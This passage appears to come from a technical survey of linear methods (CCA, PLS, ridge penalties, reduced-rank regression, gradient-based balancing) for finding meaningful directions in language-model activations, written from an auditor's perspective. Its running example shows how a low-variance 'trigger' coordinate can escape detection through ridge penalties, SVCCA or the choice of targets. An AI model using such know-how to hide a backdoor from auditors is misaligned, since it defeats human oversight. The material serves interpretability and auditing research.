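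Without the trigger, the best direction is (0, 1, 5, 0)/√26, which is 63° from w but has a correlation of 0.999 with wᵀh, so an auditor would struggle to notice that the trigger was missing.

Low-variance coordinates that have no effect on y can distort the estimated direction even more. If we add 1,000 of them to the layer, each independent and with a standard deviation of 0.01, then an estimate from 10,000 inputs gives each a random weight of about 1. Together these weights have a length of about 33, three times that of w, so the estimated direction is roughly 70° from w. Its scores still correlate with wᵀh at about 0.99, because the added coordinates vary too little to change the scores much. A direction can therefore track a quantity almost perfectly on fresh data while pointing mostly along coordinates unrelated to it.

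PLS has the opposite bias: with little data it leans towards the loud coordinates, while CCA leans towards the quiet ones.

### Perfect correlations and ridge penalties

An auditor with fewer inputs than coordinates can usually reproduce any list of target values exactly with some choice of r. The canonical correlation is then 1, even if the targets are random numbers.

Spurious correlation falls only gradually as the number of inputs grows past the number of coordinates. With d coordinates and n inputs, the squared correlation with a random target averages d/(n − 1), so 4,096 coordinates and 8,192 inputs give a correlation of about 0.7 from noise alone. Fitting m targets instead of one requires more inputs, because at least one canonical correlation equals 1 until n exceeds d + m. Auditors should therefore report correlations measured on inputs that were not used in the fit.

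The usual remedy is a ridge penalty, which replaces Σ with Σ + λI before inverting. For a single target this gives

r ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹c.

Along a principal component with variance e, the ridge penalty multiplies the least-squares weight by e/(e + λ). The weight barely changes when e is far above λ and shrinks almost to zero when e is far below it. As λ grows, the direction turns towards c, moving continuously from the CCA direction to that of the first PLS component.

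In the four-coordinate layer, a penalty of λ = 0.1 turns (0, 1, 5, 10) into about (0.003, 0.97, 1.43, 0.01), so the trigger, which is the last coordinate, loses 99.9% of its weight. A penalty strong enough to shrink the weights of a thousand idle coordinates to near zero will do the same to a trigger with the same variance, because nothing in Σ distinguishes them. Choosing λ by its performance on held-out data won't prevent this, because the trigger contributes so little to the correlation.

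Xie, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden State Variability of Pretrained Language Models Can Guide Computation Reduction*, used CCA to judge which layers of the early language model RoBERTa were best suited to a task. They computed the canonical correlation between each of the 24 layers and the class labels for six tasks. Across layers, these values correlated with the accuracy of trained probes at between 0.93 and 0.99. A close match is expected, because the canonical correlation with a label itself measures how well a linear classifier can do. Xie and colleagues still preferred a simpler score of their own, partly because the CCA result depended on the penalty, which they had to tune by cross-validation.

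Another remedy is to assume that only a few coordinates matter. Wu, Rousseau and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Canonical Correlation Analysis with Sparsity*, penalize every nonzero entry in the matrix that links the two sets of variables. They tested the method on newsgroup posts, pairing each post's vector from a text-embedding model with its weighted word counts. The directions they found were easy to interpret. One separated posts about computer hardware from posts about operating systems and graphics, and another separated American arguments over guns from discussions of the Middle East. Sparsity makes sense for words because a topic has its own vocabulary, but it is harder to justify for the residual stream, where a concept's direction can involve every coordinate.

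### Reading directions and the patterns they detect

Haufe and colleagues warn that the size and sign of a weight don't show how that coordinate relates to the signal, because a reading direction has to cancel noise as well as respond to the signal. The weights are safe to interpret directly only if the coordinates are uncorrelated, which is almost never true of activations.

Their remedy, the activation pattern Σr, extends to several reading directions at once. The patterns are then the columns of

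A = ΣRΣ_t⁻¹,

where the columns of R are the reading directions and Σ_t is the covariance of their scores. Regressing the activations on the scores gives the same answer. Canonical scores are uncorrelated, so for CCA each pattern is simply Σr up to scale. Researchers who use CCA on brain signals rely on this correction: *A toolbox for decoding BCI commands based on event-related potentials* treats canonical coefficients as filters and inverts the whole matrix of them to obtain patterns, which is equivalent when there are as many components as channels.

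From the singular value decomposition,

ρ₁Σr₁ = Cs₁,

so the pattern of a canonical direction is the covariance of the activations with its target score. With one target this is c, the first PLS component. CCA and PLS therefore describe the same relationship from two sides. In the four-coordinate layer, the reading direction is (0, 1, 5, 10) and its pattern is (10, 4, 0.2, 0.001).

Coordinate 1 has no weight in the reading direction but the largest entry in the pattern. Both are correct, because coordinate 1 tends to be high when y is high, but measuring it adds nothing to a prediction of y from the other three coordinates. The pattern doesn't identify causes, and computing it can't correct a reading direction estimated from too little data.

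### Testing the directions in between

If reading and writing call for different directions, an auditor might hope that some compromise does both well. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this with a family of directions that runs from the discriminant to the mean difference:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ.

This is ridge-penalized CCA with a yes/no label, by the same algebra that gave the Fisher discriminant. A large λ gives the mean difference. A small λ would give the Fisher discriminant if Σ_W had an inverse, but it has none here because Sadeghi and Becker had fewer texts than dimensions. As λ shrinks, the direction instead approaches the part of Δμ along which the training texts in each class do not vary. In that limit, every training text in a class gets the same score, so the correlation is again perfect but spurious.

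They measured λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. Raw values of λ would not have been comparable across models, since τ was about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma.

Sadeghi and Becker tested directions for two concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. For truthfulness, they used true and false answers to questions from TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions. For sentiment, they used positive and negative Yelp reviews. They judged each direction as a probe by how often it scored a random text with the concept above a random text without it. To judge it as a writing direction, they added it to the activations. They then measured how much the true answer gained on the best false one for truthfulness, and how much the odds shifted towards positive words such as "great" for sentiment.

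A fair comparison also has to control how strongly each direction affects the output. Mean differences change the output more per unit of length than probe weights do, so steps of equal length would favour them. Sadeghi and Becker instead measured how much each intervention changed the model's next-token predictions on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences, and compared all directions at the same average change. They set this change at roughly 0.001 to 0.003 nats, which is very small. This controls side effects only on neutral text, so the interventions could still disrupt the task itself by different amounts.

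In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe lay near λ = τ and the best writing direction lay further towards the mean difference.

| | Near λ = τ | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ranking a text pair correctly | 96–98% | 60–89% |
| Steering effect on truthfulness, relative to the mean difference | 21–64% | 100% |
| Steering effect on sentiment, relative to the mean difference | 76–100% | 100% |

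The probe did best with a substantial penalty, so neither end of the family was the best reading direction. In Gemma, the mean difference ranked true answers above false ones 60% of the time, hardly better than guessing, but it steered the model towards true answers.

Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. For each curve, they took the set of directions within one standard error of the best and checked whether the steering set lay further towards the mean difference than the probing set. It did in 59 of 60 cases, although the two sets overlapped in four of those. The exception was an early layer of Llama where the mean difference didn't steer truthfulness at all. Neighbouring layers of one model share most of their content, so the 60 cases are not independent, and they cover only three models and two concepts. But the result also held when the probe and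 the steering experiment used the same texts, and in the four cases where the researchers could test it with an intervention that rotates the activation instead of adding to it.

Most of this would follow if the model responded only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference. A direction's steering effect should then equal its cosine with the mean difference, multiplied by how much larger a push the budget allows along it. Curves predicted this way correlated with the measured ones at 0.91 or more in every case. The directions at the probe end had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46, and the budget allowed pushes 1.3 to 1.5 times as large, too little to make up for the low cosines.

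### Do intermediate directions steer better?

The evidence that a compromise can beat the mean difference is much weaker. For sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker chose the best λ on one set of reviews and tested it on another, where the compromise steered 27–56% more strongly than the mean difference. For truthfulness, the largest gain was 9.6%, just under the 10% they had required in advance.

The sentiment gain depended on which texts the researchers used to estimate the directions. In the main experiment, they estimated directions from the first 120 words of each review but steered on prompts made from the first 24 words and a closing phrase. When they estimated the directions from the steering prompts instead, the gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen. Plausibly, the mean difference computed from the longer excerpts includes content that the shorter prompts lack,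 and adjusting for the covariance removes some of it.

Results for truthfulness varied by layer. The intermediate direction clearly outperformed the mean difference at several other layers, and at one layer of Qwen it had 2.4 times the effect. The absolute gain there was small, however, because the mean difference had only about a fifth of its effect at the main layer. In the last layers of Gemma, the direction built with the λ chosen on one set of questions pushed answers the wrong way on the other set. Rotation produced gains of 73% in Llama and 40% in Qwen, but it acted more strongly on the task texts than on the neutral sentences used to set the budget, and this difference favoured the intermediate directions.

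An auditor has good reason not to steer with the best probe, but little reason to expect any particular λ to beat the plain mean difference on a new task.

Results were less clear-cut for a third concept, whether a model could reach the correct answer to a factual question. Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards "unknown". Steering with the mean difference raised the share of questions the models declined to answer by 18–44 percentage points among those they had previously got wrong with inconsistent answers, but by only 2–5 points among those where they had consistently repeated the same error. The probe direction produced a smaller rise than the mean difference in Llama, but did about equally well in Qwen and Gemma. The labels may partly explain this. Most of the "unknown" examples were questions the models already declined to answer, so both directions largely captured the difference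 between answering and declining.

### Carrying directions from one model to another

Reading and writing directions also transform differently. If a linear map M takes activations in model A to activations in model B, a writing direction v becomes Mv. A reading direction r has to give the same score as before, so it is multiplied by the transpose of the map from B back to A. When M is invertible, the result is (M⁻¹)ᵀr, the same rule as for rescaled coordinates. If the models have different widths, M has no exact inverse, and the auditor must fit the return map separately.

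Sadeghi and Becker fitted such maps on neutral text and used them to transfer both kinds of direction between their three models. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. The transferred mean differences kept 44–93% of the steering effect, a lower share than the probe in 11 of 12 cases. Directions for reading a concept may therefore be more similar across models than directions for changing it, but nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive by thresholds the researchers had set beforehand. A probe can also lose much of its separation before its ranking score falls much, and on a scale that corrects for this, the probe had the higher share in only 9 of 12 cases. The maps also fitted the concept texts much worse than neutral text, so some of the lost steering effect may come from the maps.

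When the researchers transferred probes to Gemma using the rule for writing directions, which is the wrong rule for probes, the probes lost at least 83% of their above-chance performance.

### Principal and canonical directions in Mistral 7B

Salfati applied CCA to two layers of Mistral 7B, using the output of block 15 as the activation and the output of block 31, the last block, as the target. The top 128 canonical directions overlapped only 4% with the top 128 principal components. At every number of directions tested, the canonical directions explained 23% more of the target's variance than the principal components did. Salfati concludes that high-variance directions are almost completely unrelated to the directions that predict the model's output.

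The 4% figure is hard to interpret. If overlap means the average squared cosine between the two sets, two random sets of 128 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would overlap by 3.1%. The canonical directions would then be about as close to the principal components as random directions are. We would also expect this if noise had largely determined the canonical directions.

Noise is a real possibility here. Salfati fitted the directions on 8,192 tokens from 32 passages, and each layer has 4,096 dimensions. Without a penalty, at least one canonical correlation would be exactly 1 at that sample size even if the two layers were unrelated, and many others would be high. Tokens from the same passage also resemble one another, which makes the effective sample smaller. Salfati used a ridge penalty of 0.1, but its strength depends on the scale of the activations. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker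 studied, it would be ten times the average variance in Llama and negligible in Gemma.

Even perfectly estimated reading directions could show a low overlap with the top principal components, simply because CCA divides by the variance and so puts large weights on low-variance coordinates. In the four-coordinate layer, w has less than 0.01% of its squared length along the first principal component, while its pattern has 92%, even though both describe the same canonical component. Comparing patterns with principal components would better test whether the predictive signal lies where activations vary most, and might give a very different answer. Salfati's finding that GPT-2 gets much worse when it loses its low-variance directions is more convincing, because it comes from an intervention on the model.

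### Comparing whole networks

Researchers first used CCA widely in deep learning to compare networks. They averaged the canonical correlations between two layers' activations on the same inputs to get a single similarity score. CCA suits this because two networks can represent the same information in different coordinates, and the canonical correlations don't change under an invertible linear transformation of either layer's activations.

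CCA also has this instability. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes the best-known fix, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), which Raghu and colleagues introduced in 2017. SVCCA reduces each layer to its top principal components and then applies CCA, so variance again determines which directions are kept. If an auditor kept 99% of the variance in the four-coordinate layer, SVCCA would discard coordinate 3 and the trigger before applying CCA.

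Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, asked whether such scores track what networks do. They tested a version of CCA that gives more weight to canonical directions that account for more of a layer's activity. It failed a basic check on BERT, an early language model. By this score, layer 7 differed more between two copies trained from different random seeds than it did from any other layer in the same copy, even though probe accuracy changed a lot with depth and only a little with the seed.

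CCA detected lost information better than centred kernel alignment, a rival measure that gives more weight to high-variance directions. Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, until each measure's score changed by more than it did between two seeds. The weighted CCA score reached that point with about 55% of the components deleted, when a sentiment probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 75%. Centred kernel alignment reached it at 97%, when accuracy had fallen to 63%.

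Both results are expected from a method that largely ignores variance, because it picks up low-variance directions that carry information as well as ones that differ between seeds for no important reason. In Ding and colleagues' wider benchmarks, an older measure that only allows one layer to be rotated onto the other tracked differences in function most consistently. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes later comparisons in which CCA-based scores again tracked function less closely than the alternatives.

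## Reduced-rank regression: directions that predict downstream activity

Unlike canonical correlation analysis (CCA), reduced-rank regression accounts for the target's scale. It finds the few directions in h that linearly predict as much of the target's total variance as possible, ignoring activation variance that predicts nothing.

The statistician Alan Izenman set out the method in 1975. Neuroscientists now often use it to predict one brain region's activity from another's. Wu and Pillow (2025) derive it step by step for neuroscientists in *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*. An auditor could likewise use it to predict the activity of a network's later layer from that of an earlier one.

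### The best prediction from k directions

Suppose the target y has m coordinates, centred as before, and the auditor wants to predict all of them from only k numbers, each the projection of h onto one direction. Without the limit on k, the best linear prediction is the least-squares one,

f = Bᵀh, with B = Σ⁻¹C,

where C is the cross-covariance of activations and targets. The part that least squares leaves over, y − f, is uncorrelated with every coordinate of h. For any other linear prediction p, it follows that

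E‖y − p‖² = E‖y − f‖² + E‖f − p‖².

The first term does not depend on p. The second is smallest when p is the closest approximation to f that k numbers allow, and finding that approximation is the compression problem that PCA solves. The auditor therefore fits least squares and then keeps the top k principal components of the fitted values.

The fitted values have covariance CᵀΣ⁻¹C. Each of its top eigenvectors s is a direction in target space, and the matching reading direction in activation space is

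r = Bs = Σ⁻¹Cs.

The eigenvalue is the amount of target variance that r predicts.

Wu and Pillow warn that keeping the top singular vectors of the weight matrix B, instead of using the fitted values, generally gives a different answer unless activations vary equally in every direction. The variance that a direction predicts is its squared weight times the variance of the activations along it, and B contains only the weights. In a linear network with no unmeasured inputs, using B alone finds the most sensitive directions, whereas reduced-rank regression agrees with methods that account for both variance and gradients.

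Partial least squares (PLS), CCA and reduced-rank regression all start from the cross-covariance and differ in what they whiten first.

| Method | Takes the top singular vectors of | Depends on activation scale | Depends on target scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLS (first component) | C | yes | yes |
| CCA | Σ^(−1/2) C Σ_y^(−1/2) | no | no |
| Reduced-rank regression | Σ^(−1/2) C | no | yes |

CCA and reduced-rank regression find the same directions when the targets are uncorrelated and each has variance one. They also find the same direction when there is only one target, because both then reduce to least squares.

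Like CCA, reduced-rank regression inverts Σ, so it also struggles to estimate weights on coordinates that hardly vary. Wu and Pillow recommend a ridge penalty. In their simulations, with 50 input neurons, 50 output neurons and a true rank of 2, the penalty greatly reduced the error in the weights when samples were few. Their appendix gives the solution that minimizes the penalized error, which uses the eigenvectors of Cᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹C. Their main text instead suggests running PCA on the ridge predictions, which is only approximately right unless the penalty is zero.

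### Two outputs, ranked three ways

To see how the methods differ, give the four-coordinate layer two outputs:

y_a = h₂ + noise of variance 4

y_b = 5h₃ + 10h₄

The fitted value for y_a is h₂, which has variance 4. The fitted value for y_b is y_b itself, with variance 5² × 0.04 + 10² × 0.0001 = 1.01. These fitted values are uncorrelated, so they are their own principal components. Reduced-rank regression takes y_a first because its fitted value has the larger variance.

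CCA divides predictable variance by total variance. Half of y_a's variance of 8 is predictable, so its squared correlation is 0.5. CCA picks y_b first because it is perfectly predictable and has a squared correlation of 1.

PLS uses the covariances between the four coordinates and each output. For y_a these are (10, 4, 0, 0), a vector of length 10.8, and for y_b they are (0, 0, 0.2, 0.001), a vector of length 0.2. PLS and reduced-rank regression both put y_a first, but PLS's first direction lies mostly along coordinate 1, which has no effect on either output.

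| Method | Score for y_a | Score for y_b | Score for y_b after multiplying it by ten | First direction, before multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced-rank regression (predicted variance) | 4 | 1.01 | 101 | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| CCA (squared correlation) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | (0, 0, 0.45, 0.89) |
| PLS (covariance) | 10.8 | 0.2 | 2 | (0.93, 0.37, 0, 0) |

Multiplying y_b by ten doesn't change the network's behaviour if whatever reads y_b divides it by ten. But it reverses reduced-rank regression's order of the directions, as would any factor above 2. CCA's scores stay the same, and PLS keeps its order, though a factor of 54 would reverse it.

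Noise in the targets affects CCA but not reduced-rank regression, at least with unlimited data. If the noise in y_a had variance 400, its squared correlation would fall to 0.01, but the predictable variance would still be 4. For cases where some targets are much noisier than others, Wu and Pillow describe a variant of reduced-rank regression that divides predicted variance by noise variance. When the noise is estimated from the least-squares residuals, this ratio equals ρ²/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the canonical correlation. The variant therefore ranks directions exactly as CCA does, and the target's scale again has no effect.

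### The auditor's choice of targets

The order of the directions therefore depends on which targets the auditor lists and in what units. The trigger has a large weight in the second direction, (0, 0, 5, 10), only because y_b combines it with coordinate 3. If the auditor recorded 5h₃ and 10h₄ as separate targets, the scores would be 4, 1 and 0.01, and the trigger would come last. It would come first only if the auditor multiplied its target by more than 20, which they would have little reason to do unless they already suspected the trigger.

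Repetition has the same effect as scaling. If five coordinates of a later layer each held a copy of y_b, the score for y_b would rise to 5.05 and exceed the score for y_a.

If an auditor uses a whole later layer as the target, the network determines these choices. Massive activations often give one component of that layer most of its variance, so reduced-rank regression would probably use its first direction to predict that component. The method avoids PCA's bias towards high-variance activations at the layer it reads, but has the same bias at the layer it predicts. Rescaling every target to variance one would reduce this bias, but when the data are limited it would also give pure noise as much weight as meaningful content.

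If the targets are next-token scores, weighting them equally would favour tokens that the model almost never writes, because the vocabulary contains so many of them. As with PLS, a few outputs specific to the behaviour being studied make a better target.

### Paths the auditor did not measure

Regression weights are often wrong as estimates of cause, however much data the auditor has. Suppose that

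y = wᵀh + u,

where u is everything that reaches y without passing through h. Substituting this into the least-squares formula gives

Σ⁻¹E[hy] = w + Σ⁻¹Cov(h, u).

The fitted weights equal the true ones only if u is uncorrelated with the activations. Statisticians call the extra term omitted-variable bias.

Transformers have many such paths. A later layer at one token also receives information through attention from other tokens in the same text. If h is the output of a single component, the rest of the residual stream bypasses that component. The component computes h from the stream, so h and the stream almost certainly covary.

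Suppose that coordinate 1 in the four-coordinate layer encodes the topic of the text, and that an earlier token encodes it too. A later attention head carries the topic from the earlier token to y, contributing u = 0.2h₁. Then Cov(h, u) = (20, 2, 0, 0), the extra term is exactly (0.2, 0, 0, 0), and the fitted direction becomes (0.2, 1, 5, 10). The new term alone contributes 0.2² × 100 = 4 to the predicted variance, as much as coordinate 2. But ablating coordinate 1 at the present token would leave y unchanged, because no later component uses it there.

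If the auditor can measure the other path, including it in the regression removes the bias. In *Decomposing the modulation of interactions between neuronal populations*, Celotto, Sooter and colleagues (2026) do something similar with brain data by subtracting a third variable's predictions from both the source and the target before relating the two. In their simulations, skipping this step raised the estimated rank whenever the third variable drove both, so a shared cause can add directions as well as distort existing ones.

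Auditors can also add small random noise to h while the model runs and regress the change in y on that noise, which is much harder to do in a brain. Because the noise is small and independent of u by design, the regression estimates the average Jacobian. Unlike G, the average Jacobian misses effects that cancel out across inputs.

### Copying through the residual stream

As with CCA, a later layer can also be predictable simply because the residual stream has carried its contents forward. A later activation at the same token equals

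h_later = h + (everything that later blocks added).

If the later blocks add nothing, the target equals h, so the fitted values also equal h and the best k directions are the top k principal components of h. The regression would then explain 100% of the downstream activity, but the auditor could have found the same directions with PCA.

The problem remains even when later blocks compute something useful. If the target consists of the four copied coordinates and a fifth equal to the original y = h₂ + 5h₃ + 10h₄, the first direction accounts for about 94% of the total target variance, and its score has a correlation above 0.99 with coordinate 1. An auditor could not tell from this target that the later computation ignores coordinate 1.

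High overall accuracy is equally uninformative. If a block adds a completely unpredictable component with a tenth of the stream's variance, a linear map from the block's input still explains 91% of the variance in the block's output.

Subtracting h from the target removes the direct copy. In the five-coordinate case, only y remains, and the regression recovers (0, 1, 5, 10). The subtraction doesn't remove omitted-path bias, because the later blocks' additions can still depend on other tokens. If several blocks separate the two layers, the remainder also mixes all their contributions, so a single component makes a clearer target than a distant layer.

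### A communication subspace in the visual cortex

The best-known application of reduced-rank regression is a 2019 study of monkeys' visual cortex by João Semedo and colleagues. *Inter-area communication in the brain* (Semedo, 2018) reports the experiments in detail. The researchers recorded neurons in V1 and V2, two directly connected areas, while anaesthetized monkeys viewed drifting gratings. Each of the five recording sessions used eight grating orientations, and the researchers analysed 400 trials per orientation.

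They counted spikes in 100-millisecond windows and subtracted each neuron's average response to the stimulus, so the regression had to predict fluctuations from one trial to the next. They split the V1 neurons into a source group and a target group, and used the source group to predict activity in both V2 and the V1 target group. The two targets had the same number of neurons and similar firing rates. They set the rank to the smallest number of directions whose accuracy on held-out data was within one standard error of the best.

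Predicting V2 took 2.2 directions on average, compared with 3.5 for the V1 target group, even though V2's own shared activity had more dimensions (about 5.0, against 3.7 for the V1 group). Semedo and colleagues concluded that V2 interacts with only a small part of V1's activity, which they named a communication subspace. They suggested that this could let V1 pass some signals to V2 but not others.

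They then tested whether V2 simply follows the largest fluctuations in V1 by making the predictions from the directions with the most shared variance among the V1 source neurons. For the V1 target group, these directions worked nearly as well as those chosen by reduced-rank regression. For V2, reaching the same accuracy almost always took more of the shared-variance directions than of the regression directions. Ranking by variance was therefore a poor guide to interactions between areas, although it was a good one within an area.

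The two sets of predictive directions also differed. After the researchers removed every V2-predictive direction from the source activity, they could still predict the V1 target group's activity with 31% of the original accuracy. When they instead removed the same number of V1-predictive directions, only 6% of the original accuracy remained.

These results describe only the predictable part of the activity, which was small. Prediction accuracy was about 0.15 for V2 and 0.12 for the V1 group, where 1 is perfect. Semedo's simulations suggest that random spiking, or the many V1 neurons that the electrodes missed, could explain this low accuracy.

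### How much the number of directions means

The estimated rank depends on the amount of data. With 100 trials instead of 400, Semedo found only about one direction for each target. Wu and Pillow reanalysed one of the sessions, with 111 V1 neurons and 37 V2 neurons. Accuracy peaked at rank 4 without a ridge penalty and at rank 7 with one. They used the rank at the peak, which gives higher ranks than the one-standard-error rule. The ridge version was also more accurate at every rank, so the extra directions were probably real but had been hidden by noise.

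The number of directions also depends on how varied the data are. When Semedo pooled all eight orientations, it rose to 5.2 for V2 and 9.7 for the V1 group. Wu and Pillow point out that communication can be low-dimensional within each condition but high-dimensional across all of them. An auditor who builds prompts from a single template will therefore tend to underestimate how much a layer passes on.

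The gap between V2 and V1 is better supported than either number. It appeared with natural movies and at several window sizes, and it grew with more trials. In awake monkeys, predicting another visual area, V4, took fewer directions than predicting V1, although both averages were close to one (0.66 and 1.04).

Reduced-rank regression can yield a rank of one even when the source and target don't interact. Celotto and colleagues simulated data that included such cases. Using a one-standard-error rule alone, they falsely detected an interaction in 18% of them. Adding a permutation test reduced the rate to 4%.

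### Later doubts about shared input

The phrase "communication subspace" suggests that signals travel from V1 to V2 along the fitted directions. Wu and Pillow call it misleading, because a third region could drive both areas, or the signals could run from V2 back to V1. Celotto and colleagues have dropped the term for the same reason and use "additive interaction subspaces" instead. *From correlation to communication*, a brain-imaging study, finds in a simulation that stronger shared input raises the measured connection between two regions, just as stronger direct coupling does.

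Subtracting the average response removes the activity that the stimulus evokes equally on every trial, but not shared fluctuations, such as those from changes in the depth of anaesthesia.

*Estimating null and potent modes of feedforward communication in a computational model* counters that anatomy rules out a strong influence from surrounding areas, because local projections from V1 make up about 95% of the inputs to the recorded part of V2. This is a reasonable argument against a third region as the main driver. But most of those V1 projections come from unrecorded neurons, which can covary with the recorded ones and are therefore an omitted path in the sense of the formula above.

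In one of Semedo's simulations, only 5% of 10,000 source neurons projected to the target, so a sample of 100 contained about five with any direct influence. Reduced-rank regression still found about 15 predictive directions, as many as when every neuron projected. Neurons with no connection to the target were useful predictors because they varied together with neurons that had one, so a neuron's weight is not evidence that it sends anything to the target. The simulation reproduced the small number of directions in the recordings only when Semedo made the true mapping low-dimensional, which supports the idea of a narrow channel.

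Another set of recordings came from parts of V1 and V2 that respond to different places in the visual field and so should have few direct connections. Accuracy fell to 0.06. In 29 of 40 datasets a single direction was enough, and it resembled the largest shared fluctuation in V1. The lower accuracy suggests that direct connections matter in the original recordings. The remaining direction looks like the effect of a shared influence, and a similar influence may well account for one of the two directions in the original result.

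The direction of influence between V1 and V2 is also uncertain. Semedo found that V1 tended to lead V2 early in the response to a stimulus, while V2 tended to lead V1 later on and when there was no stimulus. Some of the V1 activity that predicts V2 activity may therefore have originated in V2.

### Applications to language models

Few researchers have used reduced-rank regression to relate one transformer layer to another, though some have used it for other purposes in language-model research. *SLIM-LLMs* (Khalid, Srivastava and Srinivasan, 2025) uses it to predict which sensory words a sentence contains from 74 measures of writing style, compressed to 24 dimensions. The regression doesn't use activations.

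*A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) does use a language model's activations, but to predict brain recordings of people listening to the same words the model processed. Across three datasets and several models and layers, accuracy levelled off at tens of directions (20 on average in one dataset). Principal components generally needed hundreds to do as well. Directions transferred between participants performed about as well as directions fitted to the same person, so they were not just fitting one person's noise.

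This is good evidence that high-variance directions are an inefficient way to predict a particular target. It is weaker evidence that the brain and the model share only about 20 dimensions, because noisy recordings make weak directions hard to detect, as they did in V1 and V2. The result provides no evidence about which directions the language model itself uses, since the model doesn't compute the listener's brain activity.

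The closest application inside a transformer comes from Salfati, who tried to replace whole blocks with linear maps. For each block, Salfati used rank-limited ridge regression to predict the block's output minus its input from that input. Subtracting the input avoids the copying problem.

| Block of Mistral 7B | Share of the block's contribution that a linear map explains |
|---|---|
| 0 (first) | 17% |
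| 5 | 45% |
| 15 | 58% |
| 25 | 64% |
| 31 (last) | 93% |

In GPT-2, the figure was about 95% for every block. Salfati also cites earlier work in which Razzhigaev and colleagues found linearity scores above 0.99 for many transformer layers. They compared whole activations from one layer to the next, so copying probably explains much of the difference from the Mistral figures.

Salfati's method differs from reduced-rank regression in how it limits the rank. It keeps the directions that hold 95% of the variance of the block's contribution, whether or not the input can predict them, while reduced-rank regression would keep the directions with the most predictable variance. The difference matters most in early blocks, where a linear map can't predict most of the contribution. The rank of 773 that Salfati used for Mistral's last block therefore reflects how spread out the block's output is, and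 may be far more than the number of directions needed to predict it.

Replacing that last block with the rank-773 map raised perplexity on held-out text by only 1.71, from about 11. This is a much stronger test than the regression alone, because the rest of the model had to run on the predicted values. It supports the map as a whole but doesn't test its individual directions.

When Salfati replaced several blocks in turn with fitted maps, the explained share fell from 94% to 60% by the fifth replacement, and perplexity rose by 151. Each replacement introduced errors that changed the activations reaching later blocks, so the maps for those blocks received inputs unlike the data they were fitted on. Steering also changes later activations, so an auditor who fits predictive directions on ordinary text should refit or retest them on the steered model.

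## Combining variance and sensitivity through gradients

Reduced-rank regression estimates downstream effects from correlations, while gradients measure the downstream response directly. Several methods multiply that response by the activation covariance, and in a linear network without unmeasured inputs they find the same directions as the regression.

### Five rankings for one linear map

Suppose the later computation is y = Wᵀh, with several outputs and no noise. Each column of W holds the weights of one output. The Jacobian is Wᵀ on every input, so

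G = WWᵀ and C = ΣW.

Each selection rule then ranks the eigenvectors of a matrix built from Σ and W by their eigenvalues, which are the scores in the table. The table shows the results for two outputs of the four-coordinate layer, y_a = h₂ and y_b = 5h₃ + 10h₄.

| Method | Matrix | Score for y_a | Score for y_b |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Σ | ignores outputs | ignores outputs |
| Sensitivity | G | 1 | 125 |
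| Reduced-rank regression | ΣG | 4 | 1.01 |
| PLS (first component) | ΣGΣ | 116 | 0.04 |
| CCA | W(WᵀΣW)⁻¹WᵀΣ | 1 | 1 |

When Σ and G have the same eigenvectors, a direction with variance s² and squared response g² scores s² under PCA, g² under sensitivity, s²g² under reduced-rank regression and s⁴g² under PLS. PLS squares the variance, so it puts y_a ahead by a factor of about 2,900, compared with only 4 under reduced-rank regression.

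CCA cannot rank the outputs. For any combination s of outputs, the reading direction r = Ws gives the score rᵀh = sᵀy, which correlates perfectly with its target. Every direction that the later computation reads therefore has a correlation of 1. In practice, noise and nonlinearity determine the order of the canonical directions.

The entry for reduced-rank regression needs a short proof. Without noise, least squares recovers W exactly, and the fitted values are y itself, with covariance WᵀΣW. Let s be an eigenvector of that covariance with eigenvalue λ. The matching reading direction is r = Ws, and

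GΣr = W(WᵀΣWs) = λWs = λr.

Multiplying both sides by Σ gives

ΣG(Σr) = λ(Σr).

The reading directions r are therefore eigenvectors of GΣ, and their activation patterns Σr are eigenvectors of ΣG. Each direction and its pattern share an eigenvalue, which is the output variance they account for, and the eigenvalues sum to the total variance of y.

This also fixes the simple product of variance and sensitivity, which gave a score of 2,500 to a mixture of the unread coordinate and the trigger because it measured both quantities along the same direction. The eigenvalue multiplies the variance along the reading direction by the response along the pattern. For the original output y = h₂ + 5h₃ + 10h₄, the projection onto w has variance 5.01. If we scale the pattern so that a unit step along it raises this projection by one, the response is 1 and the product is 5.01, which is the variance of y.

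As in reduced-rank regression, rescaling the activations doesn't change these eigenvalues, but rescaling the outputs does.

### CoBRAS

*Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation* (Otto, Padovan and Rowley, 2022) introduces CoBRAS, a method of this kind for simulating fluids. The goal is to replace a simulation that has many variables with a small model that predicts the same outputs. Engineers usually choose the small model's variables with PCA, but PCA can discard low-variance disturbances that later grow and change the whole flow. CoBRAS balances the covariance of the system's states against the covariance of its gradients, which play the roles of Σ and G.

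CoBRAS compresses h to k numbers, Ψᵀh, and then rebuilds an activation from them as ΦΨᵀh. PCA uses the same directions for both steps, but CoBRAS lets them differ. With P = ΦΨᵀ and a linear output, the squared error in y is

E‖Wᵀh − WᵀPh‖² = tr[G(I − P)Σ(I − P)ᵀ].

To minimize it, factor the two matrices as Σ = XXᵀ and G = YYᵀ. The columns of X can be sampled activations and those of Y sampled gradients, suitably scaled. The error becomes the sum of squared entries of YᵀX − YᵀPX. The second term has rank at most k, so the error cannot be lower than that of the best rank-k approximation to YᵀX, which keeps its top k singular values. If YᵀX = USVᵀ, the choice

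Φ = XV_k S_k^(−1/2) and Ψ = YU_k S_k^(−1/2)

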